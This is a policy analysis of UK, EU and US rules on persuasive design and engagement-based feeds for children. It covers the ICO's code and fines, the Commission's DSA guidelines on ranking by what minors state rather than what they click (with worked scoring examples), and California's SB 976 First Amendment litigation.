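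### Is it guesswork?

Companies can object that the engagement rules require them to guess about children's welfare. A company can see that a child played for two hours, but not whether that was good for the child. It also has no threshold for when leaving becomes "difficult". Two careful designers might disagree about whether a counter showing that a child has practised French for 40 days running helpfully encourages the child or makes it painful to stop.

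In its impact assessment, *Age Appropriate Design Code* (2020), the ICO describes the cost of Standard 5 as that of identifying relevant voluntary industry codes and taking them into account where appropriate. On this reading, a company does not have to work out for itself what is good for children, because it can look up what expert bodies have recommended. The ICO adds that the code gives businesses more certainty about what the regulator expects, and that Parliament required a code because self-regulation had proved ineffective.

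This is a good answer where the outside advice is specific, as with rules on advertising sugary food to children. It is less convincing for engagement, because a designer can't tell from "remove addictive capabilities" which capabilities are addictive. The four design instructions supply some of the missing detail, but the ICO wrote those itself, after saying it was not an expert in children's wellbeing.

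The ICO concluded that the code's benefits outweighed its costs. It estimated that the roughly 290,000 businesses within scope would spend £60 million in total on getting familiar with the code, or about £2 for each child, parent and other responsible adult who stood to benefit. It did not put a monetary value on most of the other effects. It also accepted that the code "leaves room for interpretation" and that costs would therefore vary considerably. Its conclusion is a judgement and does not provide evidence that less engagement makes children better off.

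Businesses worried most about losing behavioural advertising by default and having to build different versions for different ages. The ICO replied that these costs came from existing law or from Parliament's instructions. It accepted that the code added some costs of its own, including switching off profiling for purposes other than advertising where a company did not rely on consent. The default against personalised feeds therefore comes largely from the code itself, and a company might challenge it as going further than the GDPR requires.

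### Features that use no personal data

The code's other main limit is that it can only cover features that process personal data, because the ICO enforces data protection law. It covers an app that picks the next clip based on what a particular child has watched, but the ICO's instruction on autoplay would not apply to an app that plays the next episode of a series for everybody. The code also would not cover an endless page that shows everyone the same content, or a random prize with the same odds for every player.

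A child may find these features just as hard to leave, since autoplay can make a child want to keep watching whether or not the operator knows who is watching. The code therefore addresses the problem of operators learning from misleading behaviour better than it addresses compulsive use, because it restricts how operators use data about that behaviour, and restricts a feature only when the feature is connected to that use.

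### What has the ICO enforced?

The ICO fined TikTok £12.7 million in April 2023 for breaches that included processing the data of children under 13 without parental consent. The breaches ran from May 2018 to mid-2020, before companies had to conform to the code. Harris-Davison (2026), in *TikTok loses court battle over £12.7m child privacy fine*, reports that they affected over 1.4 million children and that the ICO found TikTok had used the children's data to track and profile them.

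Under the Data Protection Act, the ICO needs a court's approval before it can fine a company over processing for journalistic, academic, artistic or literary purposes. TikTok's main defence was that its service fell into this category because it enabled users to express themselves artistically, according to *Information Commissioner secures significant victory against TikTok* (2026) by Monckton Chambers, the barristers' chambers that represented the ICO. The First-tier Tribunal rejected the argument in 2025, and the Upper Tribunal rejected it in July 2026, in *TikTok -v- Information Commissioner* (2026). The Upper Tribunal held that TikTok's own processing was not carried out for those purposes, as Howse (2026) reports in *TikTok ruling on child-privacy fine sets precedent for online platforms*. If TikTok had won, any platform that hosts users' videos could have demanded that the ICO get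 a court's approval before fining it.

TikTok could still have contested the rest of the case, but in September 2026 it dropped its appeal and agreed to pay the fine. It said it disagreed with the decision and that the case did not reflect its current safety measures (The News International, *TikTok drops appeal, agrees to pay £12.7m child data fine*, 2026).

In February 2025 the ICO opened a separate investigation, more relevant to engagement, into how TikTok uses the data of 13- to 17-year-olds in its recommender systems. It ordered TikTok to hand over information and documents, and TikTok appealed, again on the ground of artistic and similar purposes. The ICO's *Children's Code Strategy progress update* (2025) explains that TikTok did not have to supply anything while the appeal was pending. The News International's report suggests that TikTok has now dropped this appeal too. If so, the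 ICO can resume asking for the documents.

The progress update also describes research in which children understood well that their feeds reflected what they had liked, viewed and searched for. But some had seen explicit, violent or disturbing material that they did not want and could not explain. Four years after companies had to conform to the code, the ICO wrote that it was still working to understand how the code and the GDPR apply to recommender systems.

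The ICO's other large cases were about age checks and risk assessment. Reddit withdrew its appeal against a £14.47 million fine in December 2026 (Wraight, 2026, *ICO's £14.47m fine on Reddit becomes final as appeal is withdrawn*). The ICO had found that Reddit had no robust age checks, and so no lawful basis for using the data of children under 13, and that it had failed to assess the risks to children before January 2025 (quoted in Smalley, 2026, *Reddit agrees to nearly $19 million fine*). The ICO's *MediaLab penalty notice* (2026), on the image-sharing site Imgur, is based on the same two kinds of failing. *Children's privacy enforcement intensifies*, a legal commentary published by Chambers and Partners, describes the code as central to both decisions. That may be right about the code as a whole, but neither fine was for a reward loop or an autoplay button.

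The ICO has also obtained voluntary changes, mostly to privacy defaults, location sharing and targeted advertising. X, for example, stopped showing advertisements to children. The ICO's next project covers ten popular mobile games, some of which may have design features that it calls "especially intrusive", but it plans to start with privacy settings, location and advertising, then decide whether to look at anything else.

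### The new duty in the 2025 Act

Parliament has since put part of the code's approach into the GDPR. Section 81 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, in force since 5 February 2026, applies to companies whose online services children are likely to use. When these companies decide which technical and organisational measures are appropriate for protecting data, they must take into account the "children's higher protection matters": how best to protect and support children using the service, children's possibly lower awareness of their rights and of the risks of data processing, and their different needs at different ages and stages of development. The duty originated in an amendment by Baroness Kidron, a campaigner for children's rights online, according to 5Rights Foundation's *New UK data law*.

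A company that never considers children's needs now breaches the statute directly. Previously, the ICO would have had to argue from general principles and the code. "Supported" is broader than "protected", and could favour a feed that helps a child learn over one that is merely safe. But the duty only requires companies to take these matters into account, and it does not mention engagement. Like the code, it is limited to personal data.

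Under the section's final provision, the new paragraphs are "not to be read as implying anything" about what companies should consider in other cases. A lawyer therefore cannot cite the duty as a sign that services used only by adults must meet a similar standard, or that they need not.

The ICO has not yet updated the code to take account of the Act. It marks its public guide, *The Children's Code*, as under review because of the Act, and said in December 2025 that it would consider what the Act means for the code. In May 2026 it updated its general guidance, *Children and the UK GDPR* (2026), to reflect the new duty, but still referred online services to the existing code for detailed advice.

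### The government's plan for autoplay and feeds

The government has also decided to regulate some of these features directly. In July 2026, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) confirmed in *Growing up in the online world* that it would ban social media companies from offering their services to children under 16. It expects the ban to take effect in spring 2027. For 16- and 17-year-olds, social media services will have to switch off autoplay and personalised feeds by default, and restrict access and mute notifications between midnight and 6am. These teenagers will be able to change all four settings.

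DSIT defines autoplay as videos that start or continue "automatically without breaks or input from the user", with no reference to personal data, so the new rule would cover the features that the code misses. DSIT's reasons are also more direct than the ICO's argument from fairness. It cites evidence that some teenagers spend longer on social media than they intend, the same gap between plans and behaviour that Kleinberg and colleagues would use to detect moreishness. In its main consultation, 81% of respondents thought infinite scroll was particularly persuasive, compared with 78% for recommendation algorithms and 70% for autoplay. These figures are better evidence of public concern than of harm, because respondents to a government consultation are not a representative sample and a persuasive feature is not necessarily harmful.

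The plan changes the default for 16- and 17-year-olds but leaves them the final decision. For younger children, it overrides the choice to use social media at all, regardless of how good or bad a particular feed is.

In *Children Online*, the trade association techUK opposed prescriptive feature bans, arguing that they cannot keep pace with technology. It would prefer each service to assess its own risks under the Online Safety Act, supervised by the communications regulator, Ofcom. Services could then keep features that do children no harm, but it would again be difficult to judge which features those are. A rule that turns autoplay off by default is easier to check, but a 17-year-old watching a series of chemistry lectures would have to turn it back on.

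## How does EU law rank what minors say above what they click?

The British code switches profiling off by default but gives little guidance on what feeds should be based on instead. The European Commission, the EU's executive, addressed this question for minors in its 2025 guidelines on the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online intermediaries. It wants platforms to rank content mainly by what minors deliberately tell them, and to use watch time and clicks only after assessing whether this is in the minor's best interests.

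### Articles 28 and 38

Article 28 of the DSA applies to online platforms, such as social networks and video apps, which store users' material and spread it to the public. If minors can use a platform, its operator must take "appropriate and proportionate measures" to ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security for them. The European Commission's *Guidelines on measures to ensure a high level of privacy* (2025) state that an operator cannot avoid this duty by banning minors in its terms while doing nothing effective to keep them out. Companies with fewer than 50 staff and a turnover or balance sheet of up to €10 million are exempt unless their platform is very large.

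The article is more specific about advertising. An operator may not show advertisements based on profiling to a user it knows "with reasonable certainty" to be a minor. A video app therefore cannot use the volcano clips a child has watched to advertise a volcano kit to that child. This rule does not stop the app from using the same clips to choose the next video.

Article 28 does not oblige operators to process extra personal data to find out who is a minor. During the Commission's consultation on the draft guidelines, the EDPB (the joint board of Europe's data protection regulators) complained that it was unclear whether platforms had to find out how many children used them.

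Article 38 protects adults as well. It requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer a version of each recommender system that does not use profiling, such as a feed in date order. But a child has to find and choose this option. Unlike the guidelines, Article 38 distinguishes feeds by whether they profile the user, and it is debatable whether a feed built from topics the child has picked counts as profiling.

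### How binding are the guidelines?

*Der geplante EU KIDS Act*, Dreyer's German overview of the EU's plans, points out that the guidelines are not binding on platforms. They do bind the European Commission to some extent, because it declares in paragraph 12 that it will apply them and so limit its own discretion. It also calls them a "significant and meaningful benchmark" for judging platforms' compliance with Article 28. National regulators, who supervise the smaller platforms, may draw on them too.

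An operator that ranks a child's feed purely by watch time therefore does not break the law merely by departing from the Commission's guidelines. The Commission may still find a breach of Article 28, and the operator would have to argue that its other measures protect minors well enough. Following every recommendation does not guarantee compliance either, because only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret Article 28 authoritatively, and it may disagree with the Commission.

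### Features to keep away from minors

Paragraph 61(b) concerns persuasive design. The European Commission thinks operators should not expose minors to features that are "aimed predominantly at engagement" and may lead to overuse or compulsive habits. It gives these examples:

- endless scrolling
- a needless action, such as a swipe, to get updated information
- videos that start automatically
- notifications timed to regain a minor's attention
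- artificial notifications, including ones that pretend to come from another user
- signs of scarcity or urgency
- virtual rewards for performing actions, especially repeated ones

Unlike the ICO's instructions, this list also covers features that use no personal data. It targets notifications "artificially timed to regain minors' attention", so it comes closer than the FTC's abandoned proposal to separating homework reminders from alerts about a hungry virtual pet.

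The test still depends partly on a feature's purpose, which an operator knows better than a regulator. The word "predominantly" leaves mixed cases unclear, such as the streak counter in a French app. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, has asked the Commission to define the relevant design features more clearly.

The guidelines are also unclear on whether minors may switch these features back on. Paragraph 61(b) suggests that minors should not be exposed to autoplay at all. But another paragraph has autoplay and push notifications off by default, according to 5Rights' *Analysis of the Guidelines to Article 28.1 of the Digital Services Act* (2025), and users can normally change a default. The Commission partly reconciles the two by asking operators to consider removing some features or locking some settings, depending on the minor's age. Where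 minors can change a setting, they should be able to do so for one session only, with a warning and an easy way to restore the original setting. These precautions are sensible for a teenager who wants autoplay during a long playlist but not at midnight.

### What counts as saying, and what counts as clicking?

Paragraph 65 contains the rule on ranking. The European Commission defines "implicit engagement-based signals" as "signals and data that infer user preferences from their activities", such as time spent viewing content and click-through rates. It defines "explicit user-provided signals" as "user feedback and interactions that indicate users' explicit preferences", whether positive or negative. Its examples of explicit signals include choosing topics of interest, answering surveys and reporting content. A footnote adds buttons such as "Show me less/more" and "This makes me feel uncomfortable".

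Operators should give priority to explicit signals when deciding what to show minors. They may rely on implicit signals only after assessing whether doing so is in the minor's best interests. They should then define the use clearly, collect no more data than necessary, be open about it and apply safeguards. They should not use data on behaviour outside the platform, or data on behaviour within it that captures "all or most of the minor's activities". An app that logged every second of a child's viewing to rank the feed would fail this last condition even if the child liked the results.

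The Knight-Georgetown Institute describes this as the first regulatory framework to distinguish what users say from what they click. In the terms used for the American and British rules, it is a conditional bar on use. The operator may use a child's clicks in ranking only if it can give a reason that concerns the child. A feed could still use clicks to detect a child's interest in volcanoes, for example.

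A child's stated preference does not always take priority either. Operators should not show minors recommendations that could endanger them, particularly when viewed repeatedly, such as content that promotes dieting or glorifies depression. If a fifteen-year-old taps "show me more" under a dieting video, the operator should still not fill the feed with dieting content, even though the tap is an explicit signal.

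### Two videos, ranked twice

Suppose an app has to choose which of two one-minute videos to show a twelve-year-old first. Video A promises a surprise at the end and disappoints. Video B explains how a volcano forms. The app predicts that the child would watch 80% of A and 40% of B. It also predicts a 30% chance that the child would say afterwards that A was worth watching, and an 80% chance for B.

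If w is the weight on the child's predicted answer and 1 − w the weight on predicted watch time, each video's score is:

score = (1 − w) × watch time + w × answer

| Weight on the child's answer (w) | Score of A | Score of B | Shown first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (watch time only) | 0.80 | 0.40 | A |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.52 | A |
| 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.68 | B |

The order changes at w = 4/9, or about 44%. An operator that gave a survey a weight of 30% could truthfully say that it listens to children, but this child would still see A first.

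Explicit signals may not decide the order even when they get more than half the weight. Suppose a child would watch 90% of video C and 30% of video D, and would approve of C with a probability of 40% and D with a probability of 70%. With w at 0.6, C scores 0.60 and D scores 0.54, because the predicted watch times differ by more than the predicted answers do. D ranks first only if w exceeds two thirds.

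Under a stricter reading of "prioritise", an operator would rank videos by the child's predicted answer and use watch time only to break ties. This would put D above C and B above A, but it would also put a video with a 71% chance of approval above one with 70%, even if the child would stop watching the first after three seconds. The Commission does not specify a formula, so an operator can choose among these methods and defend its choice.

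### What the operator still has to decide

Children answer few surveys, and an operator has to decide how far to trust a handful of answers. A common method is to blend the child's own record with an average for other users:

estimate = (n × r + k × m) / (n + k)

Here n is the number of answers the child has given about a type of video, r is the share that were positive, m is the average share among other minors, and k sets how much weight the estimate gives to that average. Suppose 60% of minors think prank videos are worth watching, and one child has said five times that they are not. If k is 20, the estimate for this child falls only from 60% to 48%. If k is 5, it falls to 30%.

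The smaller k makes the feed respond faster, but also lets a few careless taps distort it. The European Commission leans towards responsiveness. It wants reports and feedback to have "a swift, direct and lasting impact" on recommendations, and content that a minor has reported to disappear from them permanently.

Putting what children say above what they click is harder with new users. A new user hasn't answered any questions yet, so n is zero and the app predicts the same approval for this child as for everyone else. But the app starts learning from the child's viewing within minutes, so whatever the official weights, only behaviour tailors the feed to that child. Asking for topics at sign-up would help, and an operator could also show new users a varied selection until they had given some feedback.

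An operator may predict a child's survey answers from the child's viewing history, because children who watch certain videos tend to give certain answers. The score is then nominally about what the child would say, but it is based on what the child watched. Under the Commission's definition, such a system infers preferences from activities, so it should still need a best-interests assessment, though an operator might well argue otherwise.

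Under paragraph 66, minors should be able to reset their recommended feeds "completely and permanently", which gives them some control over how their past viewing affects what they see. A reset is useful to a teenager who spent a miserable month watching break-up videos and now wants to see something else. But if the ranking formula stays the same and the teenager lingers on one such video the next evening, the feed may soon fill with them again. The Commission also asks operators to nudge minors towards searching for new content after a certain amount of interaction with the recommender, which may slow the feed's return to break-up videos.

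Platforms below the Article 38 threshold need only assess whether to offer a feed without profiling. If a platform of any size has such a feed, its operator should assess whether to make it the default. 5Rights, the children's rights charity, would like the Commission to be more direct about this. It also notes that operators make several of the best-interests assessments themselves, and that earlier research found companies interpreting "best interests" in self-serving ways. In the example, the company that profits from Video A would decide whether ranking by watch time is good for the child. Operators should publish the outcomes of their risk reviews, which gives outsiders some chance to object.

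### Is the child's word better evidence?

Explicit signals are scarce, as Kleinberg and colleagues warned, and they are not necessarily accurate, because the children who answer may differ from those who don't. A child who is bored or upset may close the app without tapping anything, while one who loved or hated a video has a reason to respond.

Answers can also be aspirational. A thirteen-year-old might select "science" and "news" because these seem like the right topics, then skip everything in both. Answers also depend on when the question is asked, since a video that seemed worth watching at eleven at night may seem less so at breakfast. Many six-year-olds cannot fill in a survey. 5Rights criticises the guidelines for providing little guidance on how children's needs vary with age, and that omission matters here.

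A "like" is difficult to classify. It fits the definition of an explicit signal because it is a deliberate interaction that seems to express a preference, but a teenager may like a friend's video out of loyalty or tap the heart by habit while scrolling. The Commission's examples of explicit signals don't include likes. If likes count as explicit, an operator could rank almost entirely by them and claim to have put the child's stated wishes first. The guidelines partly address this problem, because operators should be able to justify their choice of explicit signals by the minor's best interests, and the large number of likes available would not be such a justification.

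Still, explicit signals and watch time are unreliable in different ways. An operator can increase watch time by making a feed harder to leave, but it is much harder to make a child say that an evening was well spent when it wasn't. The operator could still try, by asking only when the child is cheerful or wording the question to invite a positive answer. But because the child's answers are harder to manipulate, there is good reason to use them to correct watch time, rather than the reverse, in a feed that relies on both.

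The approach is also less paternalistic than a ban. The child in the example can still watch Video A, search for it or ask for more like it, but the operator stops treating the child's failure to swipe away as a request. This fits Article 12 of the UN Convention and makes few demands on parents. The remaining paternalism is in the safety exceptions and the company's judgement of best interests.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

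The Commission itself enforces the DSA's special duties for very large platforms, including Articles 34 and 35, which require them to assess and reduce systemic risks to minors. When it suspects a breach, it can open formal proceedings and then issue preliminary findings. It must let the company reply to those findings before it can adopt a decision of non-compliance, with a fine of up to 6% of the company's annual revenue.

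*Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026) lists the main cases up to September. *EU finds TikTok violates digital rule book* (ABC News, 2026) covers a further finding about TikTok in July, and *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* (Dittmer, 2026) discusses another in November.

| Company | Subject | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|
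| TikTok | Infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the recommender system | Preliminary finding, February 2026 |
| Meta | Children under 13 on Instagram and Facebook | Preliminary finding, April 2026 |
| TikTok | Adults able to view minors' accounts | Preliminary finding, July 2026 |
| TikTok | "Rabbit holes" in the For You feed | Preliminary finding, November 2026 |
| Four pornography platforms | Minors' exposure to pornography | Preliminary findings, 2026 |
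| Snapchat | Protection of minors under Article 28 | Formal proceedings opened |

None of these entries is a final decision that a company broke the law. In an earlier case about persuasive design, TikTok committed in August 2024 to withdraw from the EU a TikTok Lite programme that gave users points for activities such as watching videos. The Commission made the commitment binding but did not rule on whether the programme was unlawful.

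The November finding comes closest to the problem of misleading signals. The Commission considers that TikTok failed to adequately assess and reduce the risk that its feed draws people, especially young users and vulnerable adults, into repeated exposure to content that can harm their mental health. According to Dittmer, two major studies by Amnesty International documented that children who engaged with videos about mental health could end up with a feed of depressive and suicidal content. A child who watches such a video to the end may be frightened or looking for help, but a system that relies on watch time records interest in both cases.

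Even a final decision against TikTok might not test the ranking of explicit signals above implicit ones. The duties to assess and mitigate risks come from Articles 34 and 35, which the Commission deliberately did not interpret in its guidelines. The Commission warned very large platforms that following the guidelines may not be enough to meet those duties.

### From guidance to binding law

In October 2025, members of the European Parliament called for a stricter rule than the one in the guidelines, a ban on engagement-based recommender algorithms for minors, according to Parliament's *New EU measures needed to make online services safer for minors*. A complete ban would remove the best-interests route. Parliament adopted a resolution, *Protection of minors online* (2025), in November 2025.

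The Commission chose a middle course in its proposal for an EU KIDS Act, published on 17 September 2026. The proposal is unconnected with the American bill of a similar name. *EU KIDS Act sets 6-month deadline to disable existing under-15 accounts* (Rijo, 2026) reports that recommender systems would have to give "priority and primary weight" to the preferences minors state. Operators would have to disable recommendations driven by implicit signals by default, which suggests that some minors could turn them back on. They would also have to evaluate their systems by quality, safety and mental health outcomes. "Primary weight" is firmer than "prioritise", but it most naturally means more than half, which may not be enough for a child's answer to decide the ranking. Video C still ranked above Video D when the child's answer had 60% of the weight.

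Article 9 of the proposal would turn much of the list of persuasive features into law. According to Galissaire, it would bar social media and video-sharing platforms from using designs "intended or likely" to encourage compulsive or excessive use by minors. Because the ban would cover designs that are merely "likely" to have this effect, it would not require proof of a company's motive. The need for such proof was a weakness of paragraph 61(b).

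For younger children, the proposal relies on limits instead of better evidence. Nobody under 15 could open their own account on the social media and video platforms it covers, which in practice would include all the large ones. Parents could set up a restricted account for a 13- or 14-year-old, limited to an hour a day. Dreyer notes that parents could shorten that hour but not extend it, so the proposal would override the parent as well as the child. Children under 13 could use only video services designed for their age group, through a parent's account and with recommendations switched off. From 15, teenagers could open their own account, although in Germany their parents would still have to consent to the use of their data.

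The proposal needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states (Smalley, 2026, *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law*). The Commission argues that a single age limit would replace diverging national rules. In July 2026, for example, France became the first EU country to ban social media for children under 15, with enforcement due to start in September, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Europe's plan to protect kids online goes beyond an age ban*.

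On 11 November 2026 the Commission also proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would cover consumers of all ages. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, observe that this proposal and the KIDS Act are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) reports that the proposal would extend the ban on showing minors profiling-based advertising, which applies to online platforms, to traders in general. It would also ban loot boxes (paid random prizes in games) for minors and add an off switch for addictive features, according to Stanciuc's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Parliament and the member states had not yet taken positions when the proposal appeared, and its rules would apply only 12 months after entry into force.

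The Commission's impact assessment estimates that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year. That figure includes the value of lost time, so the Commission, like the ICO, counts lost time as a harm in itself. But a feature with an off switch keeps running until the user turns it off. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, argues that the proposal still leaves too much of the work to users. The low enrolment in opt-in retirement plans supports that concern.

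## Can American states restrict feeds built from a minor's behaviour?

California and New York have gone further than COPPA by passing laws that stop operators from building a minor's feed out of the minor's behaviour. Technology companies have challenged the California laws under the First Amendment, which limits government restrictions on speech. The courts have therefore had to decide whether a feed based on a user's clicks is speech.

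### What do the state laws prohibit?

California's SB 976, the Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act of 2024, bars operators from giving a minor an addictive feed without verifiable parental consent. Edward Davila, a federal judge in San Jose, quotes the law's definition in *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). An addictive feed picks or ranks several pieces of user-made media based even partly on "information provided by the user" or on other data linked to that person or their device. The definition doesn't require proof that a particular feed is addictive. A row of volcano videos counts if the app chose them because the child had watched other volcano videos.

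The definition excludes private messages, results for search terms that the operator does not link to the user in its stored data, and posts from creators the user has expressly asked to see. California therefore distinguishes explicit signals from engagement signals, as the European Commission does, but accepts fewer of the explicit ones. The exception for requests covers particular media and creators, not topics. A child who picks "volcanoes" from a list has provided information, so a feed built on that stored choice appears to need a parent's consent, although the Commission would encourage such a feed.

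If a parent consents, the child may use the feed for one hour a day unless the parent changes the limit. Operators currently have to apply these rules only to users they know are minors. From 1 January 2027 they must apply them to everyone they have not reasonably determined to be an adult. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, proposed regulations on age checks and parental consent in May 2026, according to Law360's case page for *NetChoice v. Bonta*.

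New York's SAFE for Kids Act, also from 2024, bars platforms from showing minors addictive feeds, or sending them notifications about those feeds between midnight and 6am, without parental consent. The state's Attorney General, Letitia James, proposed detailed rules in September 2025, and the Act takes effect 180 days after she finalises them. Under her proposal, a platform would need the minor's approval before asking the parent for consent.

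California's AB 1709, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, bars platforms from providing "addictive features" to anyone under 16 from January 2027. The text reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1709* (2026) has no exception for parental consent, so a parent cannot choose to allow them. The legislature criticises infinite scroll and notifications in its findings, but the ban names only addictive feeds and autoplay. The Attorney General may add other features by regulation. A platform that does not offer under-16s an account without these features must delete their accounts and personal information. Penalties reach $50,000 per affected minor for a knowing violation.

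| Law | Ages | Restriction | Operation on the signal | Who can lift it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 976 (California) | Under 18 | No addictive feed; one hour a day if a parent allows it | Bar on use; cap | Parent |
| SAFE for Kids Act (New York) | Under 18 | No addictive feed or overnight notifications about it | Bar on use; removal of a feature | Parent, with the minor's approval under the proposed rules |
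| AB 1709 (California) | Under 16 | No addictive feed or autoplay | Bar on use; removal of a feature | Nobody |

AB 1709 began as a complete ban on social media accounts for under-16s. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) says it worked with lawmakers to turn the bill into a rule about design. The Senate passed the revised bill 39 to 0, according to Common Sense Media (2026), a children's advocacy group that co-sponsored it.

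The new law describes addictive features as ones "intended to maximize engagement that foreseeably lead to compulsive use". If a court reads this phrase as a separate test, and not just a description of feeds and autoplay, an operator could defend a feed by showing that it was designed to maximise something else.

### Speech and levels of scrutiny

The First Amendment protects expression, such as speeches, films and newspapers. Choosing which of other people's words to publish can also be expressive. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from election candidates they had criticised, because editors are entitled to decide what to print. A state normally needs only a rational reason to restrict an activity that isn't expressive, but a court applies one of two stricter tests if the activity is expressive.

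Courts apply intermediate scrutiny to laws that restrict speech regardless of its content. The state must show that the law serves an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. Courts apply strict scrutiny to laws that depend on what is being said, and few laws pass. The state must show that the law is the least restrictive means of serving a compelling interest.

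The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, applied both tests to parts of SB 976 in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (Nelson, 2025). One default setting hid a post's like count from minors. A platform could tell a minor that other people had reacted, but not how many, so the rule depended on content and had to pass strict scrutiny. The rule failed because California could have encouraged voluntary filters or educated families about them. Another default let only a minor's connections see the minor's posts. This applied to every kind of message, so it faced only intermediate scrutiny and survived. The court reasoned that it would reduce screen time because minors could no longer seek the approval of a worldwide audience.

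California intended both settings to make social media less compelling. A state evidently has a better chance of removing a persuasive feature if that feature does not consist of information for the user.

### Violent games and the California design code

Children have free speech rights. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling or renting violent video games to minors. The Court held that games are speech, applied strict scrutiny because the law singled out violent content, and found that the state's studies showed at most a correlation between violent games and aggression. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, began the litigation over SB 976 with its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2024), which opens with the decision's statement that minors have "a significant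 measure of First Amendment protection".

*Brown* also casts doubt on the idea that a parental consent rule leaves the decision to families. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the majority that laws requiring a parent's prior consent impose the government's authority, subject only to a parent's veto. SB 976 works like this, since the state sets the rule and a parent has to act to change it. But violent games were plainly speech, and the law in *Brown* singled them out because of what they depicted, while SB 976 applies whether a video is about chess or dieting.

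California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act of 2022, modelled on the British code, ran into difficulty partly because it concerned content. A federal district court blocked it in 2023, in a case that NetChoice also brought. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit upheld the part of that order covering the duty to assess and reduce the risk that children would see harmful material, because companies would have had to judge content on the state's behalf. It sent the rest back for closer analysis. The district court blocked the law again in March 2025, in *Netchoice v. AG California* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), and California appealed. Newsom signed changes to the code in September 2026, so the 2025 order concerned an earlier version. British companies can complain that the ICO's code makes them guess about children's welfare, and a similar complaint in California can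 become a constitutional claim.

### The question left open in *Moody*

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Texas and Florida laws that limited large platforms' ability to remove or demote users' posts. A majority explained that platforms express themselves when they apply their own content standards to a main feed, much as a newspaper does when it chooses articles. A state cannot make them carry messages they have decided to exclude.

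In a footnote, the Court did not decide whether feeds are speech when their algorithms "respond solely to how users act online" and give people what they appear to want, with no independent content standards. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked the same question about an algorithm that simply shows each user whatever it predicts that user will like.

*Moody* also made it harder to challenge a law as a whole. In a facial challenge, the plaintiff asks a court to block a law for everyone. Under the First Amendment, the plaintiff must show that the law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. In an as-applied challenge, a company argues only that the law is unconstitutional in its own case. NetChoice has over a hundred members, but it named only six platforms that it thought SB 976 covered, and described in detail how just three of them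 worked. The Ninth Circuit could not tell from this whether the law would be constitutional for the many other sites it might reach, such as chess.com or Airbnb, so it rejected the facial challenge to the feed rules.

NetChoice also could not bring as-applied challenges to those rules for its members, because each company's feed works differently. Judge Ryan Nelson, writing for the court, described a range from algorithms that might express a platform's own message to algorithms that might "reflect users' revealed preferences to them", which he said are probably not expressive. To determine where a feed falls in this range, a court would need evidence from the company that runs it.

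### Judge Davila's "mirror" ruling

Meta, Google and TikTok sued separately on 13 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Giants Sue California Over Social Media Access Law*. They supplied that evidence and asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped California from enforcing the feed rules against them during the case. Judge Davila refused on 5 August 2026 because the companies had not shown that their feeds were likely to count as expression.

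Davila began with the messages that the companies said their feeds conveyed. TikTok said its message was that the content fits its values and will inform or entertain the user. YouTube's was that the user will probably find the videos interesting and enriching, and Meta's was that its services reflect the user's interests. He reduced all three to roughly "we think you will find this content interesting".

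He then looked at how the feeds work. Meta's system uses the standard method of scoring posts by predicting whether a user will like them, comment on them or watch a video to the end. Davila concluded that the companies rely on predictions of what will keep a user engaged instead of judging for themselves what is interesting. He called the result "merely a mirror" of what users already seem to be interested in.

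The companies argued that people design the systems and choose their goals. Davila replied that a decision to maximise engagement is not itself a message. As California's lawyers put it at the hearing, the companies decide to show a user "blank" because the user will find it interesting, but the algorithm fills in the blank. Davila's example was a user who gets a run of cat videos because of what they have watched before, even if the company's leaders have no opinion about cats.

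The companies also argued that personalisation cannot be separated from content moderation, which *Moody* protects. Davila found that it can, because a platform first removes or demotes material that breaks its rules and then ranks what remains for each user. Rules against hate speech, for example, rest on a moral judgement that applies to all users, and SB 976 leaves platforms free to enforce such rules. Davila added that a platform's ranking may promote self-harm content that its own standards condemn, which makes it hard to treat the ranking as an expression of those standards.

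Davila was also not persuaded by the platforms' comparison with *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that stopped drug companies from using doctors' prescribing records in their marketing. The platforms argued that, like the drug companies, they were using information about an audience to tailor what they say. Davila answered that the drug companies already had a sales message, which the records made more persuasive, whereas a personalised feed has no message of its own to tailor.

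The ruling is preliminary, and Davila noted that further evidence could show the provisions to be unconstitutional. He also drew heavily on Justice Samuel Alito's separate opinion in *Moody*, including its comparison of some platforms to "dumb pipes". Only two other justices joined that opinion.

### What follows for systems that obey preferences?

Under Davila's reasoning, the more purely a system follows revealed preferences, the weaker the case for treating it as speech. An editor who picks ten volcano films for children is speaking, for example, but a company is not speaking when its software finds that a child watches volcano films to the end and supplies ten more. AEI, a Washington think tank, describes the result as leaving companies with no First Amendment rights when they feed users content they predict the users want.

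An operator accused of showing children bad material can reply that it only gives people what they choose, but in court that reply weakens its claim to free speech, because it suggests that the feed reflects users' choices rather than the operator's own views. The operator has a better claim if it says that it ranks videos by its own view of what is worthwhile, but then it has to defend that view. A company that wanted constitutional protection would therefore have some reason to rely less on engagement. Adding a few editorial rules might not be enough, though, because Davila held that a feed does not become expressive as a whole just because part of the process is.

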